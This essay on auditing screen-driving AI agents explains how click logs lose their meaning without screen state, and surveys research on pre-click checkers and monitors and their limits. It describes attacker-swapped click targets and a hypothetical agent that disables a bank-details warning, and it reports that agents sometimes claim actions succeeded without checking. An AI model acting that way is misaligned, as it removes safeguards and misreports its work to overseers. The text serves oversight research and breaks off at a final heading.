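# Auditing computer-use agents when the meaning of a click depends on the screen

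## How a screen-driving agent works and what its action log shows

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software the way a person does, through windows, buttons and text fields. It carries out instructions given in ordinary language by clicking, typing and scrolling. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) covers 87 such agents from research published between 2018 and 2024. Most worked on websites or Android phones. Only 10 ran on desktop computers, where much office work happens.

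Screen-driving agents are attractive because they can use almost any program without a programmer first building a connection to it. Early versions did this badly. When the AI company Anthropic released the ability with its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 70 to 75% for people, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*. Screen-driving is no longer obviously the weaker approach. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compares the same model on the same tasks through a graphical interface and through an API, which programs call with text commands. Across four competitions, the two scores were within four points of each other, and the graphical interface scored higher in two.

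Agents will do consequential work through screens, and somebody will have to check it. An agent's action log lists the clicks and keystrokes it sent, which gives a reviewer little information to start from.

### One turn of the loop

An agent's language model only takes in images and text and returns requests. A surrounding program, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls the harness, gives the model its inputs and carries out its requests on the computer.

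In an invented example, a finance clerk tells an agent to pay invoice 4471, for $1,240, in the company's accounting program. The harness captures a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model reads the image and returns an action, a left click 612 pixels from the left edge of the image and 418 from the top. The harness turns this request into real mouse input and sends the model a new screenshot. The model then requests a press of the Enter key. The cycle repeats until the model returns text with no action or the harness reaches a step limit.

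Between reading the image and returning an action, the agent has to convert its target into screen coordinates. Sager and colleagues call this step grounding, and give the example of "click submit button" becoming click(x, y). The mouse needs only the coordinates, so this step drops the target's name before the harness executes anything.

Sager and colleagues also write the whole run as a trajectory, *τ* = ((*o*₀, *a*₀), (*o*₁, *a*₁), …), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is the action the agent chose after it. An observation is a partial view, since a screenshot may show only the foreground application while the computer's full state includes every running process. A bare action log contains even less information because it keeps only the actions and discards every observation.

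Current products do not always alternate between looking and acting. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes batches, in which the model returns several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Only a screenshot or a zoom has to return an image; other actions can return a short text such as "OK". Several inputs can therefore occur between one image and the next, and an overseer can learn from "OK" only that the harness sent the input, not that the input did what the model wanted. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking.

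OpenAI's developer guide describes much the same exchange. Each request from the model carries a status that is easy to misread. "Completed" means only that the model has finished writing the request, and the harness may not have executed any of it yet. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a different arrangement, in which the model writes a short program that moves the mouse and presses the keys. Such a program can contain loops and conditions, so an overseer who has its text still has to work out which clicks actually ran.

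### What goes into the log

The vocabulary of actions is small. Anthropic's current tool has 17 and OpenAI's has nine, and they cover nearly the same ground.

| Kind of action | Anthropic | OpenAI | What the request carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | screenshot, zoom, cursor_position | screenshot | Nothing, or the region to enlarge |
| Clicking | left_click, right_click, middle_click, double_click, triple_click | click, double_click | A point, and any keys to hold down |
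| Moving and dragging | mouse_move, left_click_drag, left_mouse_down, left_mouse_up | move, drag | A point or a path; nothing for a bare press or release |
| Scrolling | scroll | scroll | A point, a direction and an amount |
| Keyboard | type, key, hold_key | type, keypress | A string of text, or the names of keys |
| Pausing | wait | wait | A duration, in Anthropic's version |

Looking can take up a large share of the record. *RecreationWorld* (2026) sorts the recorded calls of agents that had both a screen and a command line. For GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer of the four models compared, 49.5% of calls observed the interface and 23.4% acted on it. (A command-line call that bundled several operations counted once, so these are shares of calls and not of everything the agent did.)

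For the invoice, the actions come down to two lines:

```
left_click (612, 418)
key Enter
```

Neither line mentions an invoice, a supplier or a sum. The click may have landed on an Approve button or on something else, and the text doesn't show which. The Enter line has no position, because a key press goes to whichever part of the program has keyboard focus. A click can also lack a position, since the coordinate is optional in Anthropic's tool and a click without one happens wherever the pointer already is. The sample logging function in Anthropic's documentation records the type of action, its parameters and its result. For this click, the result would be "OK" or the coordinates again.

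Even the coordinates in a log need careful interpretation, because the model gives them in the pixels of the screenshot it received, and the harness often shrinks screenshots to fit the model's limits on image size. Anthropic's sample code, applied to a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, shrinks the image to about 88% of its width and height. A click that the model places at (612, 418) has to land at about (695, 475) on the real display. Accurate logs of the same click from the model's side and the operating system would therefore differ by more than 80 pixels horizontally, which is easily enough to point to a different button.

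*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives two useful measures for this sort of record. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct each action that are recorded. The paper's example is a database call logged without the query or the answer. The two invoice lines fail in the same way, with complete coverage but fidelity close to zero.

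### Pixels, page structure and named elements

Screenshots are one of several ways an agent can perceive an interface. In a browser, it can read the document object model (DOM), the browser's structured description of the elements on a page. On many systems it can also read the accessibility tree, a similar description that browsers and operating systems provide for screen readers and other assistive software. According to *Tactile* (2026), an element in such a tree may expose its role (such as button or text field), readable name, value, states (such as enabled, selected or focused), supported actions and position on the screen.

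A structured view lets the agent act on an element by name instead of aiming at a point on the screen. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* works from a text listing of the page in which every element has a tag, such as ref_4 for a "Search" button. The model can then ask to click ref_4, and the harness finds that element wherever it is on the page. Playwright, a widely used browser automation library, uses the same scheme. *Tactile* describes how software on a Mac can skip the simulated click and invoke the button's own press action.

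A log of named elements is easier to audit than a log of coordinates, but only if the overseer also has the listing that defines the element tags. The harness assigns these tags, and they are valid only until the page navigates or changes substantially. The line "Clicked element ref_4" is therefore as opaque as a pair of coordinates until the overseer looks up ref_4 in the listing that defined it, which shows the button and its label.

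Structured descriptions are often missing or poor. Anthropic says the tree has no useful entry for interfaces that a page draws as a picture, remote-desktop windows and some embedded frames, so Claude goes back to screenshots and coordinates. Sager and colleagues find the equivalent tree in Windows often incomplete, because programs use many different toolkits and some are very old. They conclude that a versatile agent should rely on images and on ordinary mouse and keyboard actions, which work wherever a person can work. *Tactile* instead treats accessibility data as the first interface to try whenever it exists. This disagreement is about building capable agents, but it also matters for oversight, because the design that Sager and colleagues favour for its generality produces the least meaningful action log.

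### A call that carries its meaning

Suppose the accounting program had offered the agent a purpose-built command. The log would then contain one line:

```
pay_invoice(id=4471)
```

Sager and colleagues call commands of this kind task-tailored actions, with send_email as a typical case. Zhu and Cai explain that they are easier to supervise because each call names its operation and arguments, and the service that receives it can check who is asking, reject a malformed request, record the call and return a structured answer. An auditor who has never seen the accounting program can tell from the log line what the agent asked for.

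The line is still only a request, so an auditor would want the service's reply to confirm that any money moved. It also omits the $1,240, which the auditor would have to look up in the invoice. These gaps are small compared with those in the click log, because the invoice number shows exactly where to look.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a command or API call is often easier to audit than a click but usually carries more direct authority, so a single mistaken call can do more damage. They add that a click is "low-level and weakly semantic" but can still be high-risk if it confirms a destructive action. Nobody can rank the entries in a click log by danger from their text, because a click that pays a supplier has the same form as one that closes a help window.

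### Who reads the record, and what they ask

Several parties may want to read the trail the invoice agent left. The user is the clerk who gave the instruction and wants to know whether the supplier has its money. The operator is the company that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The developer built the agent or the model inside it, and reads logs mostly to find faults. An internal auditor had no part in the task and checks it later against the company's rules. Zhu and Cai would add the supplier, who didn't instruct or run the agent but bears the consequences if the payment goes wrong, and needs some way to hear about it and object.

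These readers have very unequal access to the record. Anthropic's tool runs on the customer's side, so the screenshots, mouse actions and keyboard inputs stay in the operator's environment. Anthropic processes the images and action requests as they pass through its service, under its ordinary retention terms, and does not keep the session for anyone. So what an auditor can examine a month later depends mostly on what the operator chose to save.

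Anyone reading an agent's action log will ask what happened and whether it was acceptable. Nian and colleagues ask both questions and add a third, who or what was responsible, which makes sense only once the first two are answered. They define "auditing" as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and "auditability" as the property of a system that makes this possible.

The second question depends on the first. If the company requires a manager's approval for any payment above $1,000, an auditor needs the amount and some trace of the approval to apply the rule. The two log lines contain neither. Nian and colleagues give such cases a separate verdict, "undecidable from the record", alongside "comply" and "violate". They also prove that if a field the rule requires is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the rule stays undecidable however many events the log contains.

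Auditing happens after an action has run, so it is separate from stopping a bad action beforehand. In its integration instructions, OpenAI tells developers to check permissions before executing anything, to ask the user immediately before a financial transaction, and to hand the last step of changing a password over to the user. Anthropic advises putting any human confirmation before each action in a batch, because one batch can complete a multistep operation within a single turn. Such checks can prevent a payment that an auditor could only review afterward, though the auditor has the advantage of knowing the outcome.

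Both depend on knowing what lies under the pointer. A sample program in OpenAI's guide permits a left click only inside the boundaries of one control, and it looks up those boundaries again just before clicking, in case the page has moved since the approval. The program can consult the live page but a later auditor can't, which is a good reason to record the check when it happens. Nian and colleagues tested a layer that inspects each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record of it, and they measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action.

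## What a click means and what fixes its meaning

An auditor who knows that the pointer was over an Approve button still doesn't know what the agent approved. The action can be accurately described in at least four ways, and each requires different evidence.

### One act, four descriptions

Suppose the invoice task goes as the clerk wanted. The agent clicks, a confirmation box opens, and the agent presses Enter. The four descriptions are:

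- The input events, meaning the raw actions as the machine receives them: a left click at (612, 418) and a press of Enter.
- The elements activated: the Approve button, then the Confirm button in the box.
- The effect in the application: invoice 4471 goes from pending to approved, for $1,240.
- The step in the user's task: the agent makes the payment the clerk asked for.

Researchers who study how people use software have long worked with levels like these. *Extracting Usability Information from User Interface Events* (Hilbert and Redmiles, 2000) uses six, from fingers pressing keys up to the person's goal. Moving up a level usually requires information that the lower events don't contain. In one example, a person edits the top field of a form, presses Tab several times and edits the bottom field. The keyboard focus passes through every field in between, but the person's editing moves straight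 from top to bottom. An analysis program can detect that move only if it records which field the person last edited. Hilbert and Redmiles add that in some cases nobody can infer the task or goal from the lower events at all.

Different events can also amount to the same act. Hilbert and Redmiles describe an application that lets users print by pressing a toolbar button or by opening a print dialog and pressing OK, so two people can each print four documents and leave logs with no event in common. Identical events that amount to different acts are a bigger problem for an auditor of computer-use agents.

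The standard philosophical treatment of one act under several descriptions is Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm up and down and, in doing so, works a pump, fills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. She orders the descriptions so that each gives the intention behind the one before, and so answers the question "Why?" He moves his arm to pump, and he pumps to fill the supply. The descriptions of the invoice click form the same kind of series, from the coordinates to the button to the payment. The agent reasons in the opposite direction, starting from the payment, and the action log records only the coordinates.

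The same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action, which is intentional when described as flipping the switch or turning on the light, but not when described as alerting the burglar. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man but doesn't intentionally strike his father, even though the man is his father.

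An agent that presses Approve while the wrong invoice is open is in much the same position as Oedipus. It approves an invoice on purpose and approves that particular invoice by mistake. Anscombe points out that the answer "I did not know I was doing that" leaves the question "Why?" with nothing to apply to. An auditor who asks why the agent paid the wrong supplier may therefore find no reason for that payment, only a reason for pressing Approve. (Whether software has intentions in Anscombe's full sense is a separate dispute. The comparison needs only a target that the agent's reasoning names and its click can miss.)

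### From the event to its target

An input event reaches its target through the screen state, which is everything that decides what an input will do at a given moment: the open windows and their elements, the keyboard focus, the selection, the scroll position and any hidden modes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, write the link between event and target as a function:

Bind(*a*, *s*)

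Here *a* is an action and *s* is the state in which the computer interprets it. The function returns the "concrete element or value" that *a* refers to in *s*. Jiang and colleagues introduced it to study web pages that change after an agent looks at them but before it clicks, but it applies equally well to a screen that doesn't change. An action log records *a* but not *s*.

Small differences in *s* can change the result. In *TWS-V*, Li and Wang (2026) scrolled an application by 76 pixels after an agent had located its target, then compared seven ways to check whether the planned click was still valid. Without a check, the agent completed one goal in four and changed checkboxes it should have left alone.

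Hilbert and Redmiles compare events of this kind to remarks in a transcript. When a museum visitor says, "That is one of my favorites," anyone standing nearby can see which painting the visitor means, but someone who reads the transcript later may have no way to find out. A pair of coordinates works like the word "that", because it identifies something only to someone who can see what is on the screen.

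### Three screens behind the same two lines

Here are three screens that could have been in front of the agent when it sent the click and the Enter.

On one screen, invoice 4471 is open and the task goes as the clerk wanted. On another, the agent has opened the neighbouring row in the list by mistake, so the page shows invoice 4417, for $9,860, from a different supplier. The layout is identical, with Approve in the same place. On the third, invoice 4471 is open but a warning covers the middle of the page. The warning is that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday and somebody should check them before paying. The click lands on a box labelled "Don't show this again", and Enter presses the warning's OK button.

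| Description | Invoice 4471 open | Invoice 4417 open | Warning in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input events | Click (612, 418), Enter | Click (612, 418), Enter | Click (612, 418), Enter |
| Elements activated | Approve, Confirm | Approve, Confirm | "Don't show this again", OK |
| Effect in the application | 4471 approved, $1,240 | 4417 approved, $9,860 | Warning closed and turned off; nothing approved |
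| Step in the clerk's task | The payment requested | None; a payment nobody requested | None; a safeguard removed |

The warning screen differs from the successful one at the level of elements, but the wrong-invoice screen first differs from it at the level of effects, because the agent presses the same two buttons. In many programs, Approve is a single button that acts on whichever invoice is loaded, so the wrong-invoice screen differs in a value rather than an element. The definition of Bind allows for this by including both values and elements.

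Each event also changes the state in which the next one takes effect. Enter presses Confirm only because the click opened a dialog box with Confirm in focus. To work out what Enter did, a reader needs the state after the click, but if the agent sent both actions in one batch, the harness may not have captured a screenshot between them.

### What a picture can miss

Saving a screenshot with every event would let an auditor tell these three screens apart, because the invoice number and the warning are both visible. But if a click means different things in two states that look the same, a screenshot won't show which meaning applied.

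Li and Wang built such a pair. Their page showed a symbol to click and, below it, a visually identical copy. In one version the original stayed where the agent had found it, and in the other the two traded places. The screenshots from the two versions matched byte for byte, yet a click at the same point completed the task in one and did the wrong thing in the other. Over 20 runs of each version, a checker that compared pixels allowed every click, with 20 right results and 20 wrong ones. A policy of locating the target again each time declined to click in all 40 runs. Li and Wang write that to tell the versions apart, a checker would need evidence from beyond the screenshot, such as the identity of the code that handles the click. They staged the swap, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often real programs do anything similar.

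Ordinary programs hide state in less contrived ways. According to *Tactile*, a screenshot usually doesn't show whether a control is enabled, selected, expanded or focused. Focus matters most for keystrokes. Programs often mark it with a thin outline or a blinking text cursor, and a screenshot taken between blinks can miss the cursor. If Cancel has the focus in the confirmation box instead of Confirm, pressing Enter cancels the payment.

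In a long list, a screenshot may not show every selected row. An accounting program might have an "Approve selected" button that acts on every ticked row, including those scrolled out of view, so a click could approve thirty invoices for payment when the screenshot shows only one ticked. Modifier keys such as Shift and Ctrl can also enlarge a selection. In many lists, a plain click selects one row and deselects the others, while Ctrl-click adds a row to the selection. The log records a modifier that the agent requests with its click, but not one that a person is holding down on the same machine, and the screenshot is unlikely to show that either.

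The active account can be just as hard to see. A company may keep the books of two subsidiaries in one program, with the same layout for both and the current subsidiary's name inside a closed menu. The signed-in user also matters. The program records the approval under that person's name, and an auditor needs that name to apply the $1,000 approval rule.

The meaning of an input can also depend on a mode, a setting that makes a program treat the same input differently. In the text editor vi, typing "dd" deletes a line in one mode and inserts two letters in another, and the screen may not show which mode is on, depending on the editor's configuration. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one configuration of a device while the device is in another. People made these errors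 long before AI agents did. The chapter treats them as a joint breakdown of person and machine, since they require both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a system whose response depends on it. In a log, a mode error looks like competent work because the operator's input would have been correct in the other mode.

An accessibility tree can show which element has focus and what is selected, where programs report this. It is much less likely to show whether the accounting program is connected to the live ledger or the training copy if that setting is stored only on the server.

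### Why an event log alone cannot support a verdict

The argument has four premises.

1. An auditor's rules mostly concern effects and tasks, such as which invoice the agent approved, for how much and on whose authority.
2. An input event produces its effect only in combination with the screen state.
3. For many logs, at least two screen states fit every line, and the rules allow the effect in one and forbid it in the other.
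4. An event log doesn't record the screen state.

An auditor who has only such a log therefore cannot tell from it whether the agent did something allowed or something forbidden.

Li and Wang prove a matching result for a checker that decides before each click. Suppose a valid click and an invalid click come with identical evidence, and the checker allows clicks on that evidence with probability *p*. It wrongly allows the invalid click with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the valid one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to

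*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

whatever *p* is. A stricter threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other by the same amount. Nothing in the proof depends on when the checker decides, so it applies equally to an auditor reading the log a month later. Passing every log like the invoice one means passing the $9,860 payment, and failing every such log means rejecting the correct payment. The auditor can avoid both errors only by withholding judgement, which is what Nian and colleagues' verdict of "undecidable from the record" is for.

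The first premise includes the word "mostly" because some rules concern the inputs themselves. If a company forbids agents to type a certain password, an auditor who finds that password in the input log can tell that the agent broke the rule, whatever was on the screen.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a long log rules out many screen states. In Hilbert and Redmiles's example, a press on "OkButton" doesn't identify an action by itself, but an earlier press on "PrintMenuItem" shows that the user was printing. Similarly, if the agent typed "4471" shortly before its click, the right invoice was probably open. But their events already name their targets, and raw ones don't. The typed "4471" could have gone into a search box, a comment field or nowhere at all. Each line that might supply context needs context of its own, and the log doesn't contain the state in which the session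 began. (With that starting state, and software that always responds in the same way, an auditor could in principle send the inputs again and recover everything else.)

An agent's good track record doesn't help an auditor much in judging a particular payment. If the agent gets 98 of every 100 payments right, the auditor can reasonably be 98% confident that any one payment is fine, but would be just as confident when reading the log of one of the two bad payments.

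### Element names, stated intentions and end results

Logging the names of elements instead of coordinates is worth doing, but it would distinguish only one of the three screens. On the warning screen, the log would read "Don't show this again" and "OK", which nobody would mistake for a payment. On both of the other screens, it would read "Approve" and "Confirm".

Jiang and colleagues found the same limit when they tested ten open-source agents on web pages. Agents that acted on named elements often still worked when the layout changed, and if an element had disappeared, the action typically failed instead of affecting a different element. No design prevented failures when a value such as a price changed or a one-time code expired. One test page had instructions to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page then raised the price from $500 to $700 before the purchase, but the log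 entry "clicked Buy" would be the same at either price.

Names can also be wrong. *Tactile* warns that accessibility trees can be stale or misleading, and names that work today can break when the software changes. Named logs could also include important values, such as the invoice number and the amount. That would work for this payment, but the log would then record part of the screen state, which is consistent with the argument that an auditor needs it.

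Another remedy is to rely on what the agent says it is doing, but this may not distinguish the three screens. Agents commonly write some reasoning before they act, so the record could include the sentence "I will approve invoice 4471," which supplies the target and purpose that the coordinates lack. The agent could write that sentence on all three screens, because it has misread the number on the wrong-invoice screen and hasn't noticed the warning on the warning screen.

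In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but they serve different purposes. When a list doesn't match the basket, the man corrects the basket, while the detective corrects his list. An agent's stated intention is like the shopping list, and an auditor needs a record like the detective's. Copying the stated intention into that record would hide the mismatches the auditor is looking for.

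The difficulty remains even when people are sincere about what they intend. Anscombe varies the pump story so that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was "only doing my job of pumping". She asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so. Even if they could, the household would still have drunk the water. She says that an inquiry into intention should consider what a man actually does first, not last (quoted in Speaks (2004), *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*). Speaks is unconvinced that this reveals what intentions are, since the way we find out about a thing need not be part of its nature. An auditor, whose job is only to find out what was intended, can leave that question to philosophers.

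Stated intentions can still help an auditor recognize a mistake, but only alongside a record of what the agent did. If the agent wrote "I will approve invoice 4471" and the record shows that it approved 4417, the auditor can tell that the payment was a mistake and not part of the plan.

An auditor who ignores the clicks and checks only the result may not learn how it came about. If the ledger shows invoice 4471 approved for $1,240, the clerk has the approval they wanted. For a payment this is strong evidence, usually better than any screenshot, and checking the end state is a standard way to score agents. But a colleague could have approved the invoice by hand while the agent was doing something else, and if both used the clerk's login, the ledger entries would look alike.

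An end-state check also detects changes only where somebody thought to look. After the wrong-invoice screen, a check on 4471 correctly shows that the task failed but misses the $9,860 that went to another supplier. After the warning screen, it shows no change, although the program will no longer warn anyone about changed bank details. If the agent then tries again and approves 4471, the check passes with the warnings still off.

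A wider check can catch such changes if the auditor has a full record of the starting state. Li and Wang count a run as clean only when the agent completes the goal and makes no unintended change anywhere in the application's state. They can apply that standard because they filled their test applications with fictional data and know every starting value. In a company's live ledger, where other people post entries all day, an auditor who finds an unexpected change still has to work out whose click made it.

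## When the screen changes between looking and clicking

An agent chooses each click from a screenshot that is usually several seconds old by the time the click arrives. Other people and programs keep working during those seconds, so the click can land on something the agent never saw. An auditor may not notice this even with every screenshot from the session.

### Three screens for one click

Suppose the accounting program lists unpaid invoices, with an Approve button in every row. The agent takes a screenshot, finds invoice 4471 in the second row and decides to click its button, at (612, 418). While the model is reasoning, a colleague enters a new invoice, 4502, which goes to the top of the list and pushes the other rows down by one. When the agent clicks, the program approves the invoice now in the second row and removes it from the list. The harness then captures the next screenshot.

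| Row | Screen the agent saw | Screen that received the click | Screen captured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4417, $9,860 | 4502, $310 | 4502, $310 |
| Second, under the pointer | 4471, $1,240 | 4417, $9,860 | 4471, $1,240 |
| Third | 4390, $75 | 4471, $1,240 | 4390, $75 |

The agent has approved $9,860 for the wrong supplier. An auditor who marks the click point on the agent's screenshot will find it on 4471's Approve button, both there and in the later image. The two images differ only in the first row, and the auditor could easily overlook that difference or attribute it to a colleague's work.

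Only the middle column shows what the click did. A screenshot trail doesn't include that moment because the harness captures the screen only between actions.

Jiang and colleagues use the Bind function to define a mismatch. If *s*₁ is the screen state when the agent looks and *s*₂ is the state when its action *a* takes effect, the action has gone astray when

Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂)

A ticking clock changes the state without affecting what the click does, so a change of state alone does not meet the condition. The condition also excludes errors of aim. If the agent misreads an unchanging list and clicks 4417's button, the binding is wrong, but it is the same when the agent looks and when it clicks.

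Security researchers call this kind of mistake a "time of check to time of use" error, and it was known in operating systems long before agents existed. For example, a program checks that it may open the file at a certain path, but somebody could swap the file before the program opens it. One remedy is to keep a reference to the file itself instead of its path. Another is to make the check and the use atomic, meaning a single step that nothing can interrupt. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers give an outside agent no such atomic step and no general way to freeze a page while the agent processes it.

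### How long the gap lasts and what happens in it

The observation-to-action gap is the time between the screenshot an agent reasons from and the resulting input event sent by the harness. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured this gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks involving managing files, running terminal commands and using a browser. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

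Ten tasks on one virtual machine give only a rough estimate of the delay, but other figures are similar. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval between screenshots at 3 to 5 seconds. Jiang and colleagues estimated 10 to 15 seconds of planning time in one of their tests.

A faster model would shorten the gap between looking and clicking but might not close it. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) tests agents in games that keep running while the model responds. It distinguishes response latency, the wait for the model's answer, from action age, the time from the observation until the action takes effect. An auditor needs the action age because the result depends on the state when the action arrives. Latency and action age can differ a lot in a batch of actions, where the last click may come well after the first even though the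 model chose both from the same image.

Most screen changes between the screenshot and the action don't matter. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times on each of 100 ordinary desktop tasks from a revised version of OSWorld and recorded the screen ten times a second. The screen changed noticeably during that interval in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of the actions that had a target. If those changes were independent, about one in five runs with 20 such actions would include at least one change near a target.

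That 1.2% differs from the rate of wrong clicks because it includes harmless changes near the target, such as a flicker beside a button, and misses changes elsewhere on the page, such as a new price. It also depends heavily on the tasks. Su and colleagues used 49 web tasks from DynaCU-Bench, a set by Li and Shi in which the page changes while the agent works. With no check of the target before each click, the area around the target had changed in 15.9% of cases.

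*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) showed that an agent can choose correctly and act in time but still miss because its click coordinates come from an old screenshot. The agent had to click a balloon drifting across the screen. Chen and Wang kept the model's answer and all the timing the same, and varied only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels a second, clicks based on the agent's original screenshot always missed, while clicks based on the latest one always hit.

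They also found that an auditor can't tell what went wrong from the length of the gap. In two of their runs, a click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation and missed a notification that had disappeared. In one, the notification disappeared after the harness had committed to the click. In the other, it disappeared before that, but the latest available image still showed it. An auditor could tell these cases apart only by knowing when the notification disappeared, which the action log wouldn't show.

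### Accidents and attacks

Xu studied deliberate interference and defined the error accordingly. A click at a point *c* is a "visual atomicity violation" if:

1. *c* lies inside the element the agent means to click when it takes the screenshot, and
2. a different element, controlled by an attacker, occupies *c* when the click arrives.

This is narrower than the condition Jiang and colleagues use. It covers clicks but not keystrokes, covers elements but not values, and requires an attacker. The approval of invoice 4417 would not count, because the colleague who entered a new invoice was only doing their job.

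An auditor should generally prefer the broader condition, since ordinary websites can produce the same error without malicious intent. Jiang and colleagues describe a case on the Forbes homepage. After the page first displays, the agent picks a spot to click so that it can continue reading. An advertisement then loads over that spot, so the click lands on the advertisement and the browser goes to the advertiser's page. A person would probably have seen the advertisement appear and moved the pointer.

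To test such cases systematically, they built a benchmark called DynWeb. It has nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule, and they tested agents on five real websites as well. The 14 cases cover three kinds of change:

- In the five layout cases, elements move or something covers them. On the eBay and Amazon homepages, for example, the agent has to open one promotion from a rotating display, which may have moved on to another by the time it clicks.
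- In the seven data cases, a value changes while the controls stay where they are. An item sells out, or a share price that was rising starts to fall.
- In the two expiry cases, a one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) runs out before the agent submits it.

Seven of the ten open-source agents, including sample agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, can act on named elements. They passed all five layout cases but failed the other nine. Midscene, one of the seven, reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it did no better than agents that see only pixels. So for layout changes, how an agent acts matters more than how it perceives the page.

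These results don't show how often agents go wrong in normal use, because the artificial pages were timed to change during the gap. Some failures are also milder. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had since moved, as could happen to anyone reading out a live price. An expired password usually produces an error message that an auditor can find. The data cases are more worrying, because a purchase at the wrong price can go through without an error.

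### Checking again just before the click

One defence is to look at the screen again immediately before acting. In Xu's version, the harness takes a fresh screenshot and makes three comparisons with the moment when the agent looked:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. A score below 0.92 stops the click.
- It compares the rest of the screen, and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably in brightness.
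- It compares the lists of open windows, and stops the click if there is a new window with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

Xu ran 180 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 in which somebody deliberately and visibly changed the screen after the model looked at it but before it clicked. The check stopped the click in all 180. It took less than 0.1 seconds per action and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, although zero in 30 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

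Su and colleagues tested the same check in everyday use, as a comparison for their own system, and got more mixed results. On the desktop tasks, it added 1.4 seconds per checked click and made little difference to success. On the changing web pages, success fell from 39.5% to 33.3%. The drop was largest on live dashboards and short-lived notifications, which they attribute to the fact that a pixel comparison can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. The overall difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, but success also fell with the second model they tried. An auditor therefore can't assume that a stopped click in the record would have done harm.

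Their own system, NightWatch, uses a small model to run a fixed set of checks on the screen, such as whether the same element is still at the click point and whether anything now covers it. It raised success on the changing pages to 44.2% and reduced the share of actions with a changed target area from 15.9% to 3.6%. But its checks just before a click cover the area around the click and any new dialog box. If the invoice amount at the top of the page changed while the agent was aiming at a button at the bottom, NightWatch could let the click through.

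Jiang and colleagues check the page's structure instead of its picture. While the agent plans, their software records edits to the DOM, including changes to text and to the size of visible elements. If it has recorded any by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. OpenAI's sample agent had failed all 14 cases, but after they added the check, it ran each case ten times without failing. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Instructing the agent to watch for page changes made no measurable difference, which makes sense because the agent gets no new image between choosing an action and carrying it out.

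This check still leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last look and the action. The researchers tried to make the page change within that interval, and succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with one strategy and three of 1,000 with another. False alarms are probably the bigger problem in practice. The researchers acknowledge that websites often refresh advertisements and other features for innocent reasons, and that their software may then interrupt the agent needlessly. They suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a precondition, such as the target's identity, and carry out the action only if the precondition still holds.

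Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, already does part of this in its code for running agents. In Chromium's *tool controller*, the browser validates an action against the page content the agent last observed. If the validation fails, the browser doesn't carry out the action and writes "TOCTOU Check Failed" (short for "time of check to time of use") to a journal. According to Chromium's *actor tab data*, the stored observation includes annotated page content and the position of elements, so the browser can compare more than pixels.

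For a click by coordinates, one of the checks compares the frame (a document that may be embedded in a larger page) about to receive the click with the frame at that point in the last observation. That comparison alone would not catch the invoice error, because both Approve buttons are in the same frame. A comment in Debian's *page_tool.cc*, a copy of part of the same code, says that the browser can't make the comparison without an earlier observation. A failure in the journal is good evidence that something had changed and that the browser held back the action, but the absence of a failure is much weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since the browser may have had nothing to compare.

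After a failed check, the harness could ask the model to choose again, but the screen may change again before the new click. Chen and Wang found that when the balloon drifted at 2 pixels a second, the original click hit it in all 100 trials, while starting again from a newer screenshot missed in all 100. Starting again worked in 98 of 100 trials when a security code changed once and then stayed the same. Updating only the coordinates or the code, without consulting the model, succeeded every time in both tasks. It could not help when the right action had changed, as when a signal to buy became a signal to sell. If a system updates clicks this way, an auditor may find that the harness used different coordinates from the ones the model requested.

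### When the pictures match

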